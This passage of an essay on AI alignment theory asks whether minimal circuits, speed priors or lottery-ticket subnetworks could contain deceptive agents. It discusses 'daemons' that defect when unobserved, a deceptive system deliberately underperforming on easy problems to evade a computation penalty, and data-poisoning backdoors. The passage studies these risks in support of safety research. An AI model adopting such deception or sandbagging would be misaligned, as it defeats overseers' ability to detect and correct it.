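The replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues examined most closely is a loop of eight instructions followed by its mirror image. It copies one byte, moves to the next and repeats. It doesn't compare options or represent a goal, so it fails the internal-search test. But it reliably produces copies whatever its partner contains, so it might pass the loosest test for steering. It only works when it comes first in the pair, though. When it comes second, its partner's code runs first and may destroy it, and the replicator can't respond.

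Describing it as an agent that wants to make copies doesn't help much either. The loop has eight instructions, each chosen from ten possible ones. Writing them down takes only about 27 bits, so a description in terms of goals couldn't be much shorter.

Replicators can improve once they exist. On a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s, later replicators displaced early ones by using a more robust method of copying. Christiano's argument depends on this kind of natural selection to get from replicators to intelligent agents. The experiments support the claim that short rules can start this process, but they don't show that it leads to planners, let alone to agents that reason about other worlds.

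### A fixed number of steps

An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, which is too little for a long history of this kind. A language model with a trillion parameters, all of them in use, performs roughly two trillion operations for each word it produces. A Game of Life grid of a million by a million cells has a trillion cells, so even at one operation per cell, the model could run only two steps. If the model has 100 layers and each layer runs one step, it could run a smaller grid for 100 steps. In the mixture of programs, the first replicator took 2.5 million interactions on average, each of which could involve thousands of steps.

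Models that reason at length before they answer run the network once per word, so 100,000 words through 100 layers takes 10 million successive steps. That may be plenty for a planner but is very little for evolution. The replicators also depended on overwriting other programs. A network's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so one part can't spread by copying its code over another.

A network therefore has to store most of an agent's machinery in its weights, and a simplicity prior again penalises the agent for the complexity of that machinery. But training data can supply what the network has no time to evolve. Human writing comes from a world that has already run for billions of years, and a network that learns to predict it can pick up some of the ways people plan without simulating how those people came to exist.

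## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain an agent

A simplicity prior can give a lot of weight to short programs that simulate whole worlds because it ignores running time. A prior that penalized computation instead would give them almost none. It is less clear whether that prior would also get rid of agents.

Researchers usually ask this question about circuits. A Boolean circuit consists of logic gates (AND, OR, NOT) connected without loops. Each gate works once per input, so the number of gates measures how much the circuit computes. A program can repeat an instruction a million times without getting longer, but a circuit needs new gates for every repetition. The earlier planner, which tries every combination of 20 moves, is a short program, but as a circuit it would need more than a trillion gates. A circuit that always gives the same 20-move route needs at most 40, one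 for each bit of the route.

The minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest gates that does the task well enough. One definition from the discussion under Christiano's *Open question* gives every output a score between −1 and 1. A circuit does well enough if its average score over a fixed distribution of inputs is at least zero.

### Skipping the reasoning

Christiano suspected that a minimal circuit is never a daemon, meaning one that does its task only to serve its own ends. He reasoned that a daemon has to work out whether to do the task well. In training it always concludes that it should, so a circuit that skipped this step and always tried to do the task well would perform equally well with fewer gates, and it could never decide to stop cooperating.

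Suppose a daemon uses 1,000,000 gates to predict something and another 10,000 to decide whether predicting it well is in its interest. The first 1,000,000 gates can do the task on their own, so the daemon isn't the smallest circuit for it.

It is easy to prove that a minimal circuit can't contain an agent that contributes nothing to the score, because deleting the agent would leave a smaller circuit that scores just as well. It also can't contain a gate that is off throughout training and switches on later. If a gate has the same value on every input that counts towards the score, we can replace it with that constant, which makes the circuit one gate smaller without changing its outputs on those inputs.

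The proof assumes that we can identify the gate that holds the daemon's decision. But the parts of a computation may be extremely tangled, or even cryptographically obfuscated, so that the decision and the useful work run through the same gates. Christiano lists this as his second difficulty, after the more serious one that concepts such as "daemon" are still unclear. The natural way to prove the conjecture would be to give a procedure that turns any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller circuit without one, but no efficient procedure can do this if the daemon is obfuscated. The smaller circuit may still exist, so the conjecture could be true even though the most obvious kinds of proof fail.

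Finding minimal circuits is also very hard. According to *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a fast general method for finding them would mean that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) don't exist, and private-key cryptography depends on those. A realistic search could at best get close to the minimum. In the example above, the daemon is 1% larger than the circuit without the extra reasoning, so a search that stops within 2% of the minimum could return the daemon.

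### Upstream and downstream daemons

Wei Dai raised human evolution as a difficulty for the conjecture. Natural selection favours having descendants, but working out which actions lead to the most descendants would take far too much computation. People instead want things that used to lead to descendants, such as tasty food and allies. A minimal circuit for the same job might take the same shortcut, and would then keep pursuing food and allies even after they stopped leading to descendants.

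Christiano agreed that this was important and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon pursues something that leads to good performance in training, as eating led to descendants in evolution. A downstream daemon pursues something that good performance leads to, such as surviving the selection process, so it performs well to get it. He thought his argument was only plausible for downstream daemons, because only they reason that they should perform well.

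The maze with red doors shows why the argument does not apply to upstream daemons. If recognizing red takes 50 gates and recognizing a door takes 5,000, the smallest circuit that reaches the door in training will head for red things, so minimizing the circuit selects the wrong goal.

Christiano considered upstream daemons much more likely than downstream ones, but also much easier to deal with. For example, testing the maze network with a blue door would expose its mistake. A downstream daemon is harder to catch because it looks for the first chance to defect without anyone noticing. He wasn't sure the two kinds could be cleanly separated. He said people who worry about upstream daemons usually expect them to become downstream ones as they grow more capable. That change would require extra reasoning about training, which a minimal circuit should lack.

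### A small circuit that learns

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that some minimal circuits are dangerous. He calls a circuit deceptive if it generalizes so badly on some input that it produces a malign failure, so the term covers more than scheming. He suggests that the smallest circuit for a varied enough task may itself learn, and may learn something dangerous.

Suppose each task supplies some labelled pictures and asks for the label of a new one. For a few such tasks, the smallest circuit probably stores the answers. But a circuit that stores answers grows with the number of tasks, while one that learns from the labelled pictures can stay the same size. If each stored answer takes 1,000 gates and the learning circuit takes 5 million, the learning circuit is smaller once there are more than 5,000 tasks.

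The proof goes as follows:

1. Assume there is a set of N tasks for which the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B works by searching for a good policy and then running it.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task. It begins by choosing one of the N tasks at random, with equal probability, and then follows that task's rules and rewards. Nothing in one task can lead to another.
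4. A circuit's expected score on the large task is then

   (score on task 1 + … + score on task N) / N

This is the average from step 1, so the same circuits reach B and the smallest is unchanged. The large task sometimes begins with the bad task, and the circuit then runs a deceptive policy. The large task is therefore a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

No part of the circuit in this proof is devoted to scheming, and Hubinger thinks the circuit is in a sense trying to do the right thing. The problem is the policy it finds. The smallest circuit that searches for policies need not find the smallest policy, so any safety that comes from being minimal may not carry over to that policy. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". He adds that if real-world data roughly follow a simplicity prior, a fast learning procedure has to favour simple policies to some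 extent, which brings back the original worry about simple programs.

The gates carry out a learning procedure and run the result, so this agent is a pattern of signals that appears only for some inputs. Someone inspecting the wiring would find the learning procedure but no particular goal.

### How much the proof establishes

A commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception. It also doesn't require the circuit to search. Replacing "is deceptive" with "prints the word *purple*" gives a proof that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks prints "purple" on one of them, then some single task has a minimal circuit that prints "purple". The converse is trivial because a single task is also a set of tasks, so the claims about sets and single tasks are equivalent.

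Hubinger agreed that the result is more general than he had presented it, but said he would be much less confident of the assumptions for properties other than deception. He said the story about learning is there to make them plausible for deception. That seems right, but it means that all the evidence that minimal circuits can be dangerous has to come from the first two assumptions. The proof itself only joins several tasks into one, and nobody would have expected that step to make a circuit safe.

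Another commenter disputed the first of these. People use machine learning because they can't write an image classifier by hand, the commenter argued, but the smallest circuit need not be one that anyone could find. The commenter asked why, if a good policy exists, the smallest circuit wouldn't have it built in. Hubinger answered with the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are so many such functions that a table of answers would be enormous, and he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent. The commenter agreed that such a method would beat a table, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to beat both.

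I think Hubinger's reply makes it plausible that some minimal circuits search, but a procedure that finds the minimum of a bowl-shaped function doesn't find deceptive policies. The second assumption requires a search over a set of policies broad enough to include agents, and the post gives no example of a task where the smallest circuit that does such a search finds a bad policy.

### A circuit that has to predict an opponent

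In other counterexamples, the task involves an agent. In one, a commenter imagines playing a series of games against an opponent and training a circuit to predict the opponent's moves. If the opponent plans, the smallest accurate circuit may have to do the same planning and so contain an adversary. One could object that training a circuit to predict an adversary amounts to requesting one.

The commenter therefore supposes that the opponent knows the later games will differ from the training games. During training, the opponent plays like a different agent, one that picks strategies whose best reply is especially easy to punish. The circuit learns to predict that agent, and we learn the best reply and win. In the later games, the opponent punishes that reply.

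In a simplified version using rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock in every training game, we learn to play paper, and the opponent then switches to scissors. The smallest circuit that predicts "rock" is a constant, which contains no agent, but we still lose the later games, so losing them isn't evidence of an agent in the circuit. The smallest circuit contains an agent only if the opponent's training moves are so complicated that predicting them with the smallest circuit requires reproducing the planning behind them.

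Whether the smallest circuit reproduces the planning depends on how many steps the planning takes. A circuit can reproduce t steps of an ordinary computation with at most roughly t² gates. If the input has 30 bits and the planning takes 30² = 900 steps, the bound is about 810,000 gates, ignoring constant factors, while a table with an entry for every input would need about a billion entries. If the planning takes 2^30 steps instead, the bound is about 10^18 gates and the table is smaller. So a minimal circuit may well contain an efficient search, but it will use stored answers or a more compact method in place of a very slow one.

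In an even simpler example, the circuit must take the description of any computer program and output a record of its first 10^100 steps. If the program simulates a person, so does the circuit. The usual response to such cases is that the conjecture needs to exclude problems that already contain goal-directed behaviour. Nobody in the discussion said exactly how to do this, and it would exclude many problems, including predicting human writing and Christiano's own example of predicting his behaviour.

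Suppose an agent moves at random 5% of the time, and a circuit has to predict each move with high probability. The smallest such circuit won't memorize the random moves, so it will predict what the agent would have done without the noise. Playing the predicted moves would then serve the agent's goal more reliably than the agent's own play did.

A later commenter asked whether the search for minimal circuits is ever responsible for the danger. In the examples so far, something else always is. The opponent is part of the task, the deceptive policy comes from a learning procedure inside the circuit, and the network that heads for red was trained on data that don't distinguish red things from doors. Minimizing the circuit fails to prevent these problems, and in the red-door example it helps select the wrong goal, but it doesn't add an agent that is useless for the task.

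### Whether search is worth its cost in a network

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) questions whether the search in Hubinger's first assumption is likely in real networks. It challenges the argument that search is a compressed way to store good behaviour. The shortest program for a task is often a wasteful search. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. The program is very short but needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items.

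A network has a fixed amount of computation and memory. The post's example has at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Whatever the network uses to compare options, it can't use to run a better policy directly, so the post predicts that gradient descent will find something more like a diffuse collection of heuristics.

The argument allows for exceptions. In randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit, search may be the best use of the budget. The argument also doesn't apply to systems that steer without comparing options, such as thermostats and more elaborate controllers. These would still be mesa-controllers in Demski's sense.

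John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the post defines search too narrowly and that the term should cover any general method that takes a problem and returns a good solution. People rarely list their options and evaluate each one. They break problems into smaller ones and reason by analogy, and he thinks these methods work across so many problems that training would favour them. The post's author answered that this is "not very search-like". They disagree less about what networks do than about which methods count as search on the continuum from brute force to direct calculation. Another commenter expected many learned heuristics to guide a small amount of efficient search, which seems the most likely outcome for hard tasks.

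The number of bits needed to specify a search also depends on the network's structure. A plain feedforward network passes the input through each layer once and uses each weight once, so a search that repeats the same step 20 times needs 20 copies of it in successive layers. If one copy takes 500 bits, the search takes 10,000 bits, while a network that could reuse the step would need only 500 bits plus a counter. Gradient descent also has to learn each copy separately, because it can't copy a useful step from one layer to another.

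Transformers apply the same weights to every word, but they do so in parallel within each layer, so the computation for one word can't use the result for another from the same layer. Recurrent networks feed their results back through the same weights. The Sokoban networks are recurrent, which may be part of why they learned such a compact way of extending plans. Language models can also reuse their weights on earlier results by writing out their reasoning and reading it back. The objection about copies is therefore much weaker for models that reason at length before answering than it was for the networks people had in mind in 2022.

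Gradient descent doesn't search for minimal circuits. The designers choose the size of the network, and every input goes through all of it, so an idle part that occupies spare capacity adds no computation. The proof that minimal circuits contain no idle agents therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, and could do so only if something penalized the computation.

### Speed priors

A speed prior favours programs that need less computation. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed the original version for predicting data, long before anyone connected it with deception. It roughly adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits. A 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps counts as 140 bits, and a 130-bit program that runs for 2^5 steps counts as 135. The second program is longer, but it is so much faster that it is 32 times as probable.

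Alignment researchers use "speed prior" for almost any penalty on computation. They hope that planning a deception, or checking whether training is over, takes time that an honest system doesn't need. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) points out that the effect depends on whether the prior penalizes average or maximum computation. Suppose half the tasks need 100 units of computation and half need 10. An honest program uses 55 on average. A deceptive program that uses the 90 spare units on each easy task to plot uses 100 on every task. Both programs use at most 100, so a limit on the maximum doesn't distinguish them, but a penalty on the average does.

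The post considers several ways to apply such a penalty. Engineers could train a tiny network, then slightly larger ones, and stop at the first that performs well, but the post calls this "clearly doomed" because of the cost of retraining. They could instead run one small network repeatedly and reward it for finishing in fewer passes, or let a large network answer from an early layer when it can. Developers already want faster models, so they might adopt these methods with little persuasion. But an already deceptive system could get around them by deliberately underperforming on easy problems to get more time.

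Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) discusses a related hope from Christiano and two colleagues, who wanted to train a model to report what it has learned. The model could translate what it has learned into an honest answer, or it could predict what a person would say and give that as its answer. Simulating the person seems to take much more computation, so a penalty on computation might favour the honest method, although they couldn't guarantee that this method would always use less. If the model already simulates people for some other purpose, reading the answer from that simulation may take almost no extra computation.

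The main objection is that selecting only for speed favours memorization. The fastest way to answer a fixed set of training questions may be to look the answers up in a table, which is useless for new questions. Lookup is not the fastest method for every task, since a circuit can tell whether a number is odd by reading only its last bit, but most interesting tasks have no such shortcut. *Deception?!* suggests also testing whether a model generalizes. A commenter replied that most models that pass such a test would be the same tables with just enough extra entries to pass.

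"Fastest" is also hard to define. *Getting up to speed* gives a standard example in which the best method for recognizing a certain kind of string takes time proportional to N log N on a machine with one tape and to N on a machine with two. Different ways of counting time can therefore select different programs, and only some of those might be safe. Hubinger's objection applies here too, because a fast program that learns may still learn a slow and deceptive policy.

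A prior that penalizes both running time and program length, as Schmidhuber's does, avoids the worst of the memorization but hardly penalizes a daemon's extra reasoning. The daemon with 1% more computation would lose only about 1% of its weight for being slower. If its extra reasoning took 20 bits to write, the length penalty would cut its weight by a factor of about a million, and so would provide nearly all the protection against it. A speed penalty harsh enough to make 1% more computation decisive would probably favour lookup tables over anything that generalizes.

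## Whether an untrained network already contains agents

Agents may be more likely in an untrained network than the earlier count of random patterns suggested, because that count covered only patterns in unbroken stretches. Parts of a network can work together without being next to each other. Experiments with image classifiers have shown that choosing freely which connections to keep, and deleting the rest, uncovers far more in a random network.

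### Lottery tickets

In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin of MIT proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. Engineers could already delete, or "prune", most of a trained network's connections with little loss of accuracy, but networks that were this sparse from the start usually trained badly. Frankle and Carbin trained a large network, kept the connections with the largest final weights, reset those weights to their original random values, and trained this smaller network alone. On small image tasks it matched the full network with less than a fifth of the connections. When they gave the same connections new random values, the small network learned more slowly and less well. They called the combination of connections and lucky starting values a winning ticket.

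*The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, the lottery ticket hypothesis, is that trainable subnetworks ("tickets") exist, and many experiments support it. The second is Frankle and Carbin's "untested conjecture" that gradient descent succeeds by finding and training such a subnetwork. Large networks would then be easier to train because they contain more tickets.

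The lottery ticket hypothesis needed a correction for larger networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Frankle and others later found that the pruned network matched the full one only if they reset its weights to values from early in training, not from before training. In these cases, the winning ticket wasn't complete when training began.

Other researchers found subnetworks that work without training their weights. In 2019 Hattie Zhou and others at Uber left a network's weights random and chose only which connections to keep. Their best subnetwork labelled about 65% of pictures correctly in a test with ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and others found a subnetwork of a large random network that sorted ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories with about 73% accuracy. A well-known smaller network does about as well after ordinary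 training.

Ramanujan and his colleagues trained the network by choosing which connections to use, without changing any weights. They gave each connection a score, used only the connections with the highest scores, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent on over a million labelled photographs.

### Counting subnetworks

Each connection in a network can be kept or deleted, so n connections give 2^n subnetworks. Even a network with 1,000 connections has about 10^301 of them. If a randomly chosen subnetwork has a chance of 1 in 2^b of behaving like a particular agent, then

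expected number of matching subnetworks = 2^(n − b)

With n = 1,000 and b = 200, the figure assumed earlier for a simple planner, the expected number is 2^800, provided that a network of this size can hold such a planner. A pattern that an observer may assemble from any of the connections can be nearly n bits long, compared with at most about log2 n bits, or 10 bits here, for a pattern in an unbroken stretch. In this sense, a large random network contains almost every small agent, along with almost every other small function.

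But someone still has to specify which subnetwork is the agent. Specifying an arbitrary subnetwork takes n bits, one for each connection. It takes fewer if many subnetworks would do, because we can go through them in a fixed order and give the number of the first match. If the agent itself takes b bits to specify, we should expect to find a match after about 2^b tries, so its number also takes about b bits. Since this is as much information as specifying the agent directly, the rule applied to the rock implies that the random network has supplied essentially none of the agent.

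When an untrained network is pruned to match a smaller one, the information about the smaller network is in the choice of which weights to keep. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) proves that a random network can be pruned to approximate any given smaller network if it is wider by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the smaller network's size. The method builds each weight of the smaller network by adding up several random ones. For example, 20 random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, and for almost any target between −1 and 1, one subset's sum is within about 0.00001 of it. Choosing that subset takes 20 bits, while writing down the target directly to the same accuracy takes about 17.

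*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* also notes that these subnetworks "do not exist in plain sight". Finding them is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works, and most experts doubt one exists.

An even more extreme example is a network in which every pair of neurons is joined by many connections, with strengths of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, both positive and negative. Deleting some of these connections can produce nearly any strength between any two neurons, and so nearly any circuit with that number of neurons. This network "contains" every agent that would fit in it, although all networks of this kind are alike and nobody has put information about agents into them.

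Unlike a rock, a random network can be trained, and training can push unwanted weights towards zero, which has much the same effect as deleting them. The subnetworks are therefore possible results of training, whereas no similar process removes parts of a rock until an agent is left. But the number of subnetworks that are agents doesn't by itself show whether training is likely to produce one.

### A dog detector before training

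John Wentworth doubts that networks contain even a dog detector before training. He means a neuron that, while the rest of the network runs normally, is active when the picture shows a dog and inactive otherwise. If such a neuron existed, training would only have to strengthen its connection to the output, and "picking the winning ticket" would be a good description of learning.

Wentworth's argument compares the number of neurons with the number of functions they could compute. There are 2^100 possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, and 2^(2^100) ways of sorting them into two groups. Most of these functions would need enormous circuits, but the number of small circuits also grows much faster than the number of neurons in a network, so no network is large enough to have a neuron for most of them. Many different functions would count as recognizing dogs, and Wentworth accepts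 that dog detectors are more special than arbitrary functions, but he doesn't think they are special enough for an untrained network to be likely to contain one. This last step is a judgement, since he doesn't calculate what share of random neurons would detect dogs.

Very simple detectors are much more likely to arise by chance. Suppose a neuron takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, with a random weight for each pixel. To respond to a vertical edge, dark on the left and light on the right, it roughly needs three negative weights in the left column and three positive ones in the right. On average, one random neuron in 64 has these signs, so a layer with a few hundred should have several edge detectors. This fits an older finding that small image networks can work almost as well with random filters in their early layers as with learned ones, as long as the later layers are trained.

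The subnetworks that Zhou and Ramanujan found don't contradict Wentworth, because they recognize objects only when the rest of the network is disconnected. In the intact network, other connections feed into the same neurons and change what they compute, so perhaps none of those neurons correlates much with the presence of a dog. In that case, gradient descent would not be especially likely to strengthen them.

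One reply to Wentworth is that requiring a single neuron to detect dogs is too strict. If some weighted sum of many neurons is high for dogs and low for everything else, gradient descent can find the right weights fairly easily. Wentworth accepted that something more general than one neuron might be appropriate. But a planner has to do more than a dog detector. It has to keep track of a situation and work out what would follow from several actions, and a weighted sum of random neurons doesn't obviously do either.

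### Demski's argument

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues that a network may contain something deceptive before training starts. The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers train a network on some set of examples and scores, T.
2. They could have used a different training set, T′, which would have made the same network behave almost identically on T but badly on certain inputs that T doesn't include.
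3. According to lottery-ticket thinking, the ticket that would make training on T′ succeed is already in the network when training on T begins.
4. That ticket does well on T, so nothing in T counts against it, and training on T may find it fairly easily.

There may then be a good chance that the network ends up behaving as if the engineers had trained it on T′.

There is good evidence for the second step. Security researchers have shown that tampering with a network's training data can give it a backdoor, so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when a particular signal is present. A network can therefore learn such behaviour from examples, but this doesn't show that the behaviour was there before training.

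Demski came up with the argument as an objection to one version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because he found the conclusion silly. The existence of T′ alone didn't seem to him enough reason to expect bad behaviour after training on T. He later became less sure that the conclusion was wrong.

There is a strong case for his original reaction, because the same reasoning applies to every other way the network might behave on the missing inputs. Suppose there are 100 of these inputs, with two possible responses to each. That gives 2^100 patterns of response, and for each one we can imagine a training set that would teach it. If each of these training sets has its own ticket, and all the tickets do equally well on T, they can't all be likely to be the one that training finds, because their average chance is 2^-100.

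So the argument is incomplete without a reason to give the deceptive pattern more weight than the others. One possible reason is the earlier argument that an agent can be a compressed form of the behaviour it produces, including its bad responses. But an honest system that applies the same rule everywhere may also have a short description. The two description lengths would have to be compared, and the number of tickets in the network doesn't show which is shorter.

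Demski's conclusion matters even if deception at the start is fairly unlikely, because some plans for making AI safe assume that there is none. Under these plans, researchers start with a system that is willing to accept correction and try to show that each step of training keeps it that way. As in a proof by induction, they also need to show that the first case holds, which here means that the starting system is willing to accept correction. Demski's point is that people need to justify the common assumption that a random network can't be actively deceptive.

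Demski illustrates the problem with what he calls the ensemble learning hypothesis, which treats a big network as a large collection of hypotheses that learning sorts through. If a network must be big enough to represent both deceptive and honest behaviour to learn either, then both are present at the start, and a method that works only while no deception is present could never begin. He admits that this version is "a bit sloppy".

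### Replies to the argument

One commenter suggested that the deceptive ticket might be outnumbered. If a network's behaviour is an average over 1,000 tickets that all do equally well in training, and one of them is deceptive, the other 999 would outweigh it on unfamiliar inputs. Demski thought this might be a good answer for a particular safety plan if the proportions were favourable. But a plan that requires no deception at all would still rest on a false assumption. The answer also depends on averaging. If training instead picked one ticket at random and dropped the rest, one network in a thousand would be deceptive, with no other tickets to outweigh the deceptive one.

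The same commenter suggested that training on T′ might create the deception instead of finding it. A person could perhaps be brainwashed into committing murder on hearing a codeword, while behaving normally the rest of the time. Whatever makes this possible is there before the brainwashing, but it is just the ordinary person, on whom the codeword has no effect. Similarly, the ticket that would have become deceptive under T′ may be an ordinary piece of network that becomes something harmless under T.

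The best reply to the argument seems to be that Frankle and Carbin's tickets are subnetworks that learn well, and they have to be trained before they can do anything useful. So a ticket that could learn to deceive is not deceptive before training. Demski agreed that this reply fits the original hypothesis and would ease his concern, but said it fits less well with Wentworth's version, in which training creates much less.

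A third reply is that weak deception may not improve a network's training score. The usual argument that training preserves deception assumes a competent deceiver, whose score would fall if it became less deceptive. If a network has only a faint tendency to deceive, many small changes would probably improve its score without strengthening that tendency, and some may weaken it. Demski agreed that the amount of deception matters, but noted that different training methods would tolerate different amounts, so anyone who relies on this reply has to specify how much is too much.

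The maze example, where a partial planner gained nothing, gives this reply some support. Deceptive alignment also requires a model of the training process, and a random network is very unlikely to start with both a working planner and a working model of that process.

### The tangent-space version

Wentworth's version treats a network as a function f of an input x and a list of parameters θ. Training begins at random values θ0 and changes them by some amount Δθ. If the change is small enough, the new output is approximately

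f(x, θ0) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ0)

The derivative ∂f/∂θ measures how much the output for input x would change if each parameter were raised slightly. The dot means we multiply each parameter's change by its derivative and add the results. Wentworth calls the set of all functions we can write in this form, for any Δθ, the parameter tangent space.

For example, a tiny network might multiply its input x by two weights, 3 and 2, so that its output is 6x. Raising the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.2x, and raising the second by 0.1 adds 0.3x. If we do both, the formula predicts an output of 6.5x. The true output is 3.1 × 2.1 × x = 6.51x, so the formula is off by 0.01x. If we raised both weights by 3, the formula would give 21x instead of 30x.

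The random starting values fix the derivatives, and therefore which functions the formula can produce. Wentworth proposes treating these functions as the lottery tickets. Training then amounts to solving linear equations, with one equation for each training example and one unknown for each parameter. With 10,000 examples and a million parameters, there are infinitely many solutions, and training picks one.

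The evidence for this picture is that the parameters of very large networks change only slightly during training. Researchers have also solved the linear equations directly, and the results are usually only slightly worse than those of ordinary training. But most of these comparisons use fairly easy problems, on which older methods already did well. The linear version also can't explain how networks learn new internal features, because its neurons keep computing what they computed at the start. The planning channels in the Sokoban networks appear to be learned features.

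If the tangent-space picture is right, it weakens the reply that T′ would create the deception. Training on T and training on T′ both select from the same fixed set of functions, so any deceptive function that training on T′ could reach is also available when training on T, and it fits T equally well.

But it is even easier for a function to be in this set than to be computed by a subnetwork. When a network has many more parameters than there are examples, the set usually contains a function for almost any combination of responses to those examples and a few extra inputs, including functions that misbehave on the extra inputs and functions that behave well on them. None of these functions is running inside the untrained network. Each is what the network would compute after a particular change to perhaps a billion parameters, and the size and direction of that change contain the information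 that specifies the function.

The tangent-space picture also makes planners harder to explain. If training can't give any neuron a new function, a planner would have to come from the combined effects of small changes to a random network. That may be possible in a large enough network for a narrow set of inputs, but it is hard to see how it would produce a compact procedure that still works on a larger board, as the Sokoban planner did. A real network that learns to plan has therefore probably left the tangent space.

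### Whether training picks out a ticket

The fourth step of Demski's argument assumes that if a good ticket is present, training can find it. Something like this happens in some very simple cases. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) studies a task in which the data form clusters in four directions. A network with one hidden layer needs a neuron pointing into each of the four quadrants, so four neurons are enough if they start in the right places. If each neuron starts in a random quadrant, four neurons cover all the quadrants only about 9% of the time, while ten do so about 78% of the time. In the paper's simulations, the larger networks made consistently fewer errors on new data, except when the clusters overlapped so much that no network could do well.

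Martinelli's team tested the idea more directly. They trained networks with four hidden neurons to imitate a teacher network of the same size. Depending on their starting values, some networks imitated the teacher perfectly and others got stuck. The team then took the successful starting values, which are winning tickets by definition, and added one neuron with random weights. Every enlarged network contained a winning ticket, but only about 65% of runs succeeded.

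They then tried to make winning tickets fail. In a network trained on small colour pictures, they restored some of the connections deleted around each ticket, with starting weights chosen to oppose the ticket's first learning step as strongly as possible. Training went on as usual after that step, but the tickets still ended up less accurate than they were without the restored connections. For a ticket to win, the rest of the network also has to settle into a state where it doesn't interfere.

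The failure rate also falls far more slowly as networks get larger, in measurements by Martinelli and colleagues, than it would if each subnetwork were a separate lottery ticket. A network with eight hidden neurons contains 70 different groups of four. If each group failed 90% of the time (a number chosen for illustration) and the groups were independent, all 70 would fail only about once in 1,600 runs. The groups aren't independent, because they share neurons and because every neuron's learning depends on the output of the whole network.

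They offer another explanation for why large networks are easier to train. A small network can get stuck at a local minimum, a point where every small change makes the error worse. An extra neuron adds new directions in which the parameters can move, and one of these may reduce the error. In their example, a three-neuron network imitating a four-neuron teacher got stuck. They went back to the starting values and split one neuron into two near-copies that together did the same job. Training slowed at about the same error as before, but then the two copies drifted apart and the network went on to match the teacher.

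This removes much of the reason to believe the third step of Demski's argument. If large networks learned by finding tickets already present at the start, a large network's success in learning T′ would be good evidence that the right ticket was there. If they instead succeed because they have more ways to escape bad solutions, the initial network may have contained nothing corresponding to the deceptive behaviour. The 65% result also counts against the fourth step, since training won't necessarily use a ticket that is present.

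However, most of these results come from very small networks, and Martinelli and colleagues don't claim that the lottery picture never holds. They study whether training reaches a good solution, while Demski's argument is about which of several good solutions it reaches. Interference from the rest of the network can also spoil an honest ticket as easily as a deceptive one.

Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, is closer to the lottery picture than the title suggests. The paper analyses networks with one hidden layer and finds that some neurons do start with an advantage. Each neuron's incoming weights point in some direction, and early in training they turn towards a direction that is useful for the task. The closer a neuron is to that direction, the faster its weights grow. The ratio between the sizes of two neurons with the same target direction changes roughly as

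e^(c × (cos δ1 − cos δ2) × t)

where δ1 and δ2 are their angles from the target, t is the training time, and c depends on the learning rate and the data. If c × t is 10 and the two cosines are 0.9 and 0.5, the first neuron's lead grows by a factor of e^4, or about 55. Once the leading neurons have reduced the error, there is little left to drive the growth of the others, so they don't catch up.

Pinson tested this by training a network with 250 neurons to sort 200 greyscale pictures into two groups, one of aeroplanes and cats and the other of cars and birds. When the weights started very small, a neuron's direction before training predicted well how large its weights would become. With more ordinary starting weights, and with 2,000 pictures, the relationship was weaker but still present. Prediction can't be perfect, partly because groups of neurons learn at different speeds and partly because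 the useful directions change as the error falls.

This supports a modest form of the third step in Demski's argument, because what is present at the start influences what training strengthens. But the advantage belongs to single neurons that happen to point in a helpful direction. Such a neuron, like an edge detector, takes only a few bits of luck, so its presence doesn't suggest that the untrained network contains anything as complicated as an agent for training to select.

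Pinson's analysis also suggests a problem for the fourth step. The neurons in these networks output zero unless their total input is positive, and a neuron learns only from the examples that switch it on. Suppose part of a network would cause bad behaviour in response to some signal, but all its neurons stay off on every example in T. Then T doesn't count against this part, just as Demski says, but it doesn't strengthen it either. The neurons keep their random starting weights, or smaller ones if the training method also shrinks unused weights, as many do, so any competence they have must have come from chance.

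A deceptive part can grow during training only if it is active on T and helps with it. Its bad behaviour on other inputs would have to come from the same mechanism that makes it useful, as it would in a planner that does the task well while pursuing a different goal. Such a planner would be a working agent, and training could build it even if the untrained network contained nothing like it.

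## Whether training resembles a random draw weighted by simplicity

Nearly all the probabilities so far describe random strings, random programs, or random networks that happen to do the task. Engineers train their systems instead, so these probabilities apply to real systems only if training behaves like a random draw, weighted by simplicity, from everything that fits the data. *How complex are myopic imitators* assumes this outright, and several groups have tested parts of the assumption on small networks.

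### Why some functions come up more often

The parameter-function map is usually very uneven. Some functions have far more parameter settings than others, so random sampling finds them more often.

In *Why AI works*, Fink (2026) gives an example small enough to count exactly. His machines consist of layers of logic gates, and each gate reads every output of the layer below. In the smallest machine, two gates read two inputs and a third gate combines their results. Each gate can be any of the 16 logic functions of two inputs, so there are 16^3 = 4,096 machines, but they compute only 16 different functions. Of these machines, 680 compute "always true" and 168 compute "exactly one input is true", whereas an even split would give each function 256. One reason "always true" is so common is that if the third gate is "always true", the other two can be anything, which accounts for 256 of the 680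 machines.

| Function | One gate | One layer below the top gate | Three layers below |
|---|---|---|---|
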